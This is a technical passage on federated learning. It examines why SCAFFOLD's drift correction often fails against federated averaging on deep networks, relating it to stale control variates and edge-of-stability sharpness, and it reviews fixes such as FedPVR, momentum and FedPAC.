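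Even the best shared model can underfit an individual client. Su and colleagues measured this in simulations with 20 clients and 100 parameters, where the clients' true models differed by up to a distance Γ. A client with 50 examples did better with the shared model than with one trained on its own data until Γ reached about 7.5. For a client with 500 examples, the limit was about 0.3. Sharing one model helps clients that would badly overfit alone and hurts those with enough data to learn their own. The number of local steps barely changed either limit.

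Distinguishing regularisation from underfitting requires training and test loss from the same run, and a comparison with a model that has less drift. If a smaller η, more rounds or a correction such as SCAFFOLD lowers both losses, the original model was underfitting. If it lowers training loss but raises test loss, drift was reducing overfitting. Central training stopped at its best point is another necessary baseline, because if it does equally well, drift offers no benefit beyond early stopping. Accuracy should be measured as well as loss. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of server momentum, a setting of 0.1 gave the lowest test loss, but 0.7 gave the highest test accuracy.

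## Why does SCAFFOLD often fail to beat federated averaging on deep networks?

Comparing FedAvg with SCAFFOLD is a fair test of drift only if SCAFFOLD's correction works. It usually works on convex problems, but on deep networks SCAFFOLD often trains no better than FedAvg and sometimes does much worse. We can't learn much about drift from the comparison until we know why the correction fails there.

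### Results on deep networks

*TCT* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on convex and non-convex problems, with CIFAR-10 split over ten clients. On the convex problem, SCAFFOLD consistently beat FedAvg, and its performance hardly changed with the split. On the non-convex problem, training ResNet-18, both methods lost accuracy as the clients' data grew more different. When each client held two classes, SCAFFOLD reached 46.75% accuracy after 200 rounds, compared with 56.86% for FedAvg and 91.9% for central training.

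SCAFFOLD did better in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data* (Li, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022), which trained the convolutional network VGG-11 and the small residual network ResNet-8 with ten clients that all took part in every round. SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 9 points. The paper's own method, which corrects only the last layers, beat SCAFFOLD in most of them.

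In *Not All Federated Learning Algorithms Are Created Equal*, Baumgart, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested stability by training on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. They counted a run as a catastrophic failure if accuracy fell by more than half in a single round. SCAFFOLD failed in one of ten runs on homogeneous data, in six at α = 10 and in all ten at α = 1 or below. FedAvg never failed. At a learning rate of about 0.03, SCAFFOLD did not fail either. In their other tests, SCAFFOLD's accuracy varied slightly more between clients than FedAvg's on heterogeneous data, and 100 rounds took 34% longer on a machine without a GPU.

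Those studies are two to four years old. The most useful recent comparison is in *Taming Preconditioner Drift* (2026), where Liu, Shang and colleagues sampled 10 of 100 clients per round and took 50 local steps. Over eight combinations of network, dataset and split, SCAFFOLD and FedAvg never differed by more than about half a point. The table shows some of these results alongside the older ones. ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base are vision transformers, and ViT-Base started from pretrained weights.

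| Study | Network and dataset | Split | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | two classes per client | 56.9% | 46.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | α = 0.1 | 82.6% | 80.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | α = 0.5 | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Li and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | α = 0.1 | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | α = 0.1 | 38.8% | 43.8% |
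| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | α = 0.1 | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | α = 0.1 | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 89.4% |

Results were similar for language models. When Liu and colleagues trained small LLaMA models on web text for 100 rounds, SCAFFOLD's training loss was 0.13 lower than FedAvg's at 60 million parameters and 0.01 higher at 350 million. SCAFFOLD did beat FedAvg by well over seven points with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 in *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026), but it followed a different schedule within each epoch than the other methods did, so the runs didn't use equal computation.

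SCAFFOLD trails FedAvg most when each client has data from only one or two classes. Elsewhere, the result varies with the set-up. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, SCAFFOLD trailed FedAvg by two points in one study and led by five in another. Yu and colleagues used batches of 64 and about 390 local steps per round, while Li and colleagues used batches of 256 and about 200 steps. Noisier gradients and longer rounds both make control variates less accurate, so these choices may explain some of the difference between the studies.

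### Out-of-date control variates

SCAFFOLD computes its control variates from old gradients, so their accuracy depends on how well those gradients match the current model. When the server samples 10% of clients per round, a participating client last took part ten rounds earlier on average. With 50 local steps per round, its control variate comes from a model about 500 steps old. This staleness may be why SCAFFOLD's advantage disappeared in Liu and colleagues' runs. Tovmasvan and colleagues' proof that partial participation can limit the gain from local steps is consistent with this explanation.

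*FedEve* (2025) attributes SCAFFOLD's poor results on FEMNIST partly to this staleness and partly to clients having unequal amounts of data. With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, a client with ten times as much data takes ten times as many local steps. It adds the same correction, c − c_i, at every step, so any error in the correction moves its model ten times as far. In the FedEve experiments, SCAFFOLD tended to fail when one client had much more data than the others.

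SCAFFOLD can also fail without either problem. It has lost to FedAvg when clients were equally large and all took part in every round, so the control variates were only one round old. Li and colleagues point to a related finding by Defazio and Bottou (2019) that, on a single machine, variance reduction methods barely reduced variance in deep networks. SCAFFOLD's correction comes from these methods, so even fairly recent gradients may be a poor guide in a deep network.

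### Is non-convexity to blame?

Yu and colleagues attributed the failure to the non-convex loss and noticed that it was concentrated in the later layers. Their ResNet-18 trained by FedAvg had 56.9% accuracy. Retraining only the output layer centrally, with the other layers frozen, raised this to 77.9%, and retraining the last two of the seven blocks raised it to 87.0%. When the frozen layers had random weights instead, the same procedure gave 35.4% and 67.3%, so FedAvg had learned useful features in the early layers, but the later layers made poor use of them.

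Their remedy, train-convexify-train (TCT), runs FedAvg for 100 rounds and then replaces the network with its linear approximation around the resulting weights. The output becomes a linear function of the network's derivatives with respect to its parameters, and TCT keeps a random 100,000 of these derivatives. The clients then use SCAFFOLD to fit the labels with a squared loss, which is now a linear regression.

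With two classes per client, TCT reached 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In its regression stage, SCAFFOLD was faster with longer rounds, whereas FedAvg did worst with the longest rounds tested, 1,000 steps. So SCAFFOLD's correction can handle extreme heterogeneity in a model with enough parameters to be useful. But TCT still needs FedAvg to learn the features. When Yu and colleagues started TCT from random weights, it did worse than FedAvg alone.

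Linearising a network trained with squared loss makes the loss quadratic. The loss is then convex and its Hessian is constant, so a learning rate that suits the curvature at the start of training suits it throughout. In a deep network the curvature changes during training, and Khandelwal and colleagues argue that this change, rather than non-convexity itself, is why SCAFFOLD performs poorly.

### The edge of stability

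Gradient descent with learning rate η should diverge once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues showed that neural networks usually train right at this limit. The sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, a phase they called progressive sharpening. In the next phase, the edge of stability, the sharpness hovers around 2/η while the loss jumps up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

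The valley loss h(v)u²/2 from the discussion of local SGD shows why training doesn't diverge. When the curvature h(v) exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots and u grows. But the gradient along the valley is h′(v)u²/2, so a large u pushes v towards lower curvature. Once h(v) falls below 2/η, u shrinks. Damian, Nichani and Lee proved in 2023 that gradient descent stabilises itself in this way on more general losses.

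Progressive sharpening does not always occur. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle and the learning rate leaves it room to rise.

The usual smoothness proofs in optimisation theory take the largest curvature L as given and require η to be small enough for that L. At the edge of stability, L instead adjusts to the chosen η.

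### Why SCAFFOLD's error grows with ηKL

SCAFFOLD needs this adjustment more than FedAvg does, as a short calculation shows. Let all clients take part, and let each c_j be the mean of client j's K gradients from the previous round, at local models z_1, ..., z_K. For SCAFFOLD to work, c_j must be close to client j's gradient at the current local model y. Since a gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved,

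‖∇f_j(y) − c_j‖ ≤ (L/K) × (‖y − z_1‖ + ... + ‖y − z_K‖)

Averaged over a round, y and the old models are K steps apart. If each step has length η‖g‖, where g is a typical corrected gradient, the error is at most about

ηKL‖g‖

The correction is therefore reliable only when ηKL is well below 1, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee holds only for η at most of order 1/(KL).

Now suppose the sharpness L is near 2/η. Then ηKL is about 2K whatever the learning rate, or 64 for 32 local steps. Lowering η doesn't help, because the sharpness can rise until the product is the same as before. Only taking fewer local steps per round reduces it, but the method is meant to allow long rounds. Baumgart and colleagues did fix SCAFFOLD's failures by lowering the learning rate, but their runs may have been too short for the sharpness to reach its new limit.

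SCAFFOLD can still converge when the condition is violated. In the two-client quadratic example, it converged to the optimum with ηKL = 4, and the errors shrank along with the steps as the model approached the optimum. At the edge of stability, the model keeps bouncing across the steepest directions, so its steps don't shrink to zero. The bound also describes the worst case, in which all the movement is along the sharpest direction, so the real error may be smaller and has to be measured.

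### Measuring sharpness and the correction together

Khandelwal and colleagues trained fully connected networks and convolutional networks of three to seven layers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. By default, they used 5,000 images, eight clients, full-batch gradients, η = 0.01 and K = 32. They controlled heterogeneity by sorting a fraction of the images by label (90% by default) and shuffling the rest before dividing them among the clients.

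On CIFAR-10, both FedAvg and SCAFFOLD showed progressive sharpening followed by a plateau. For example, when SCAFFOLD trained a fully connected network with η = 0.005, the loss fell smoothly for about 500 steps. The local sharpness then reached a plateau of about 1,250 and the loss began to oscillate. SCAFFOLD's sharpness and loss were generally more erratic than FedAvg's.

They then varied one setting at a time for a three-layer convolutional network:

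- Halving the learning rate doubled the sharpness at the plateau, as in ordinary gradient descent.
- Changing K had almost no effect.
- The fall in FedAvg's plateau from about 550 to 350 came as the sorted fraction rose from 0 to 90%. SCAFFOLD's plateau changed little until the 90% split, where it became very erratic.

These plateaus are above the single-machine limit, which is 200 for η = 0.01. Khandelwal and colleagues have no formula for them, but they are far above SCAFFOLD's limit of 1/(ηK). With η = 0.01 and K = 32, that limit is about 3, and the measured sharpness was in the hundreds. Longer rounds widen the gap, because the limit falls as K rises and the plateau doesn't.

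To test whether the correction degrades, they defined a measure called update misalignment. At each local step, it is the distance between the direction in which a client steps and the global gradient at that client's current model, averaged over clients. For FedAvg, the direction is the client's own gradient, so misalignment measures how much the clients' gradients differ. For SCAFFOLD, it measures how much of that difference remains after the correction.

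Misalignment and sharpness both tend to rise during training, which would make them look related even if they weren't. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore removed the slow trends and correlated what was left, using networks of three depths and two dataset sizes on CIFAR-10. The correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.81 for SCAFFOLD and from −0.16 to 0.16 for FedAvg. When sharpness spiked, SCAFFOLD's estimate of the global gradient got worse, while FedAvg's steps, which use no old gradients, were about as far off as usual.

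### Higher training loss on CIFAR-10, lower on MNIST

MNIST was a natural comparison because the networks there soon fitted the data, and their sharpness rose modestly before falling towards zero. The table gives the training loss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

| Images | Layers | CIFAR-10, FedAvg | CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD | MNIST, FedAvg | MNIST, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
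| 1,250 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.0642 | 0.0067 |
| 1,250 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.0749 | 0.0092 |
| 1,250 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.0489 | 0.0062 |
| 625 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.0612 | 0.0019 |
| 625 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.0700 | 0.0009 |
| 625 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.0276 | 0.0002 |

SCAFFOLD's loss was higher than FedAvg's in every CIFAR-10 row and at least seven times lower in every MNIST row. The seven-layer MNIST networks are as non-convex as the CIFAR-10 ones, which is strong evidence against the simple form of Yu and colleagues' explanation. TCT's success fits the new explanation as well as it fits theirs, because a linear model with a squared loss can't sharpen.

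The evidence for sharpness as the cause is still indirect. MNIST differs from CIFAR-10 in more than its sharpness, and the correlation doesn't establish that sharpness damaged the correction, since violent oscillation could both raise sharpness and damage the correction. The learning rates also complicate the comparison. Khandelwal and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, and FedAvg always did best with 0.05 and SCAFFOLD with 0.01. Since 0.05 was the largest rate tried, an even larger one might have suited FedAvg better. At 0.05, FedAvg's sharpness should plateau at a low level, and it began above 500 and then stagnated or fell during these runs. FedAvg's weak correlation therefore comes partly from runs with different dynamics.

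A better test would keep sharpness low on CIFAR-10 and check whether SCAFFOLD overtakes FedAvg. Caldarola and colleagues unintentionally came close to this. When each client held a single CIFAR-10 class, using sharpness-aware minimisation on the clients lifted SCAFFOLD from well below FedAvg to above it. The sharpness explanation predicts this result, although they did not track SCAFFOLD's misalignment.

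The study is also small by current standards. It covers only image classification, with eight clients and at most 5,000 images, and most runs use a single random seed. It also uses full-batch gradients, whereas real clients train on random batches, whose noise adds error to the control variates and changes how sharp the model becomes. Khandelwal and colleagues list transformers, language tasks and stochastic gradients as extensions.

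### Did the correction remove a useful regulariser?

If drift regularises deep networks, SCAFFOLD could do worse than FedAvg even when its correction works as designed. SCAFFOLD should then have a lower training loss than FedAvg but a higher test loss.

On CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD did not reach the predicted lower training loss. Its training loss was higher than FedAvg's in all six of Khandelwal and colleagues' settings. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of failure with a larger network and random batches. For both methods, training and test accuracy were close to each other and far below those of central training. Losing a regulariser would not make the training data harder to fit, so SCAFFOLD failed at optimisation in these experiments.

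If correcting client drift removes a regulariser, the effect of removing it could show up in the MNIST runs, where SCAFFOLD did fit the training data much better. Khandelwal and colleagues report no test results for those runs, so they leave the question open.

A direct test would need a task on which the correction works, which means low sharpness or short rounds, and on which the network can overfit. It could then vary the strength of the correction instead of switching it on or off:

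y ← y − η(g − s(c_i − c))

Here s = 0 is FedAvg and s = 1 is SCAFFOLD. If drift regularises the model, the training loss should be lowest near s = 1 and the test loss at some smaller s, even when every run trains for as long as it needs. If both losses are lowest at the same s, drift doesn't regularise. The learning rate and weight decay would need tuning for each s, because a well-chosen weight decay might have the same effect as drift. The clients should also use random batches, because local steps can only benefit from gradient noise if the gradients are noisy.

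### Correcting only the last layers

Li and colleagues' method, federated partial variance reduction (FedPVR), comes closest to such a dial, although it varies where the correction applies instead of how strong it is. They first measured where clients disagree, using drift diversity. If m_i is client i's change to the model in a round, drift diversity is

Σ_i ‖m_i‖² / ‖Σ_i m_i‖²

The diversity of the clients' changes is 0.1 when ten clients make identical changes, and 1 when their ten changes are equal in length and at right angles to one another. In VGG-11 trained by FedAvg, the early layers had similar diversity on heterogeneous and homogeneous data, but the final classification layers had much higher diversity on heterogeneous data.

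FedPVR therefore uses SCAFFOLD's step on only the last three layers of VGG-11, or the last layer of ResNet-8, and plain SGD on the rest. Its control variates are small, so it sends only 1% to 5% more data than FedAvg, while SCAFFOLD sends twice FedAvg's data. After 80 rounds, FedPVR beat SCAFFOLD in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and trailed by 0.3 points in the other. Its largest lead was on CIFAR-100 with VGG-11 and α = 1, where it reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 50.6% for SCAFFOLD and 45.0% for FedAvg. Central training for the same number of epochs reached 56.3%.

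Li and colleagues also varied the layer at which the correction starts. Learning was faster the later the correction started, up to about the tenth of VGG-11's 20 layers, after which the exact position made no clear difference. Learning was by far the slowest with no correction. Li and colleagues suggest that diversity in the early layers lets clients learn richer features, while agreement in the classifier keeps its decisions unbiased. This resembles Collins and colleagues' result that drift between heads can reveal shared features, but here the useful drift would be in the feature layers.

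A simpler reading is that the correction helps only where clients disagree by more than the error of the control variates, because it replaces the disagreement with that error. Clients already agree fairly well in the early layers, so a correction there adds error and removes little disagreement. On this reading, drift in the early layers is harmless but doesn't help. Li and colleagues' results can't separate the two readings, because they compare test accuracy and speed without reporting training loss. FedPVR slightly beat central training in a few settings, which favours a real regularising effect, though ten local epochs with averaging differ from central training in other ways too.

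### Adding momentum

Another repair makes the clients' steps more alike by mixing in a direction that they all share. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Benefits Non-IID Federated Learning Simply and Provably*, add momentum to both methods. In SCAFFOLD-M, client i steps along

β(g − c_i + c) + (1 − β)m

where m is the average direction of all participating clients' steps in the previous round and β lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out the control variates gives FedAvg-M. With β = 1 these are the original methods. With β = 0 all clients take identical steps, so there is no drift, but they also learn nothing from new data. In between, m acts as an anchor, and it scales down whatever error the control variates contain by a factor β.

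When all clients take part, adding momentum to FedAvg (FedAvg-M) makes its convergence rate independent of heterogeneity, without control variates. When clients are sampled, momentum reduces the slowdown from absent clients. If S of N clients take part per round and there is no batch noise, SCAFFOLD's bound on the squared gradient is LΔ/R times (N/S)^(2/3), where Δ is again the initial excess loss. With momentum (SCAFFOLD-M), the factor (N/S)^(2/3) becomes 1 + N^(2/3)/S. With 100 of 1,000 clients per round, the factors are 4.6 for SCAFFOLD and 2 for SCAFFOLD-M.

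Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Momentum helped both, and with ResNet-18 it helped more at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.5. For the hardest case, where two of the ten clients took part in each round at α = 0.1, they plotted the best accuracy reached so far, so the plot would not show any collapses in accuracy during training.

Momentum has not helped consistently in later work. Liu and colleagues tested FedCM, which Cheng and colleagues say is the same algorithm as FedAvg-M. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it beat FedAvg by about six points at both levels of heterogeneity. In the other six comparisons, on Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes) or with ViT-Tiny, it trailed FedAvg by 5 to 10 points. An anchor built from the last round's steps is also an old gradient, so it too should be a poor guide where the curvature is high.

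### Drift in second-order optimisers

Many practitioners now train networks with optimisers such as Muon, SOAP and Sophia, which pass each gradient through a preconditioner, a transformation built from recent gradients that evens out the curvature between directions. Liu and colleagues call these second-order optimisers and point out that they add a new kind of drift. Each client's preconditioner adapts to its own data, so the server averages steps taken under different transformations. They measure this preconditioner drift as the mean squared distance between the clients' preconditioner states and their average.

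The effect can be large. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, clients running Muon reached 67.3% accuracy at α = 0.1 but 49.9% at α = 0.05, where FedAvg with plain SGD reached 56.8%.

In Liu and colleagues' method, FedPAC, the server averages the clients' preconditioner states and sends the average back, so every client begins the round with the same state. Each local step then gives equal weight to the client's own preconditioned gradient and to the average update of the previous round, which is the same kind of momentum that Cheng and colleagues use. With Muon, FedPAC reached 71.9% and 65.6% on the two splits.

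At α = 0.05, plain SOAP reached 58.2% accuracy, compared with 62.1% when only the preconditioner was shared, 61.1% with only the momentum correction, and 64.2% with both. Accuracy again peaked below full weight on the shared direction, at a weight of 50%, and fell to 58.9% at a weight of 90%.

FedPAC keeps nothing on the clients between rounds, so it avoids control variates that are many rounds old. With SOAP it sends three times as much data as simple averaging, although a compressed version sends only 10% more and keeps most of the gain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that on nearly homogeneous data FedPAC can do worse than the optimiser it is meant to correct. Much of the improvement over SCAFFOLD comes from the optimiser itself. At α = 0.1, Muon with no drift correction beat SCAFFOLD by more than six points.
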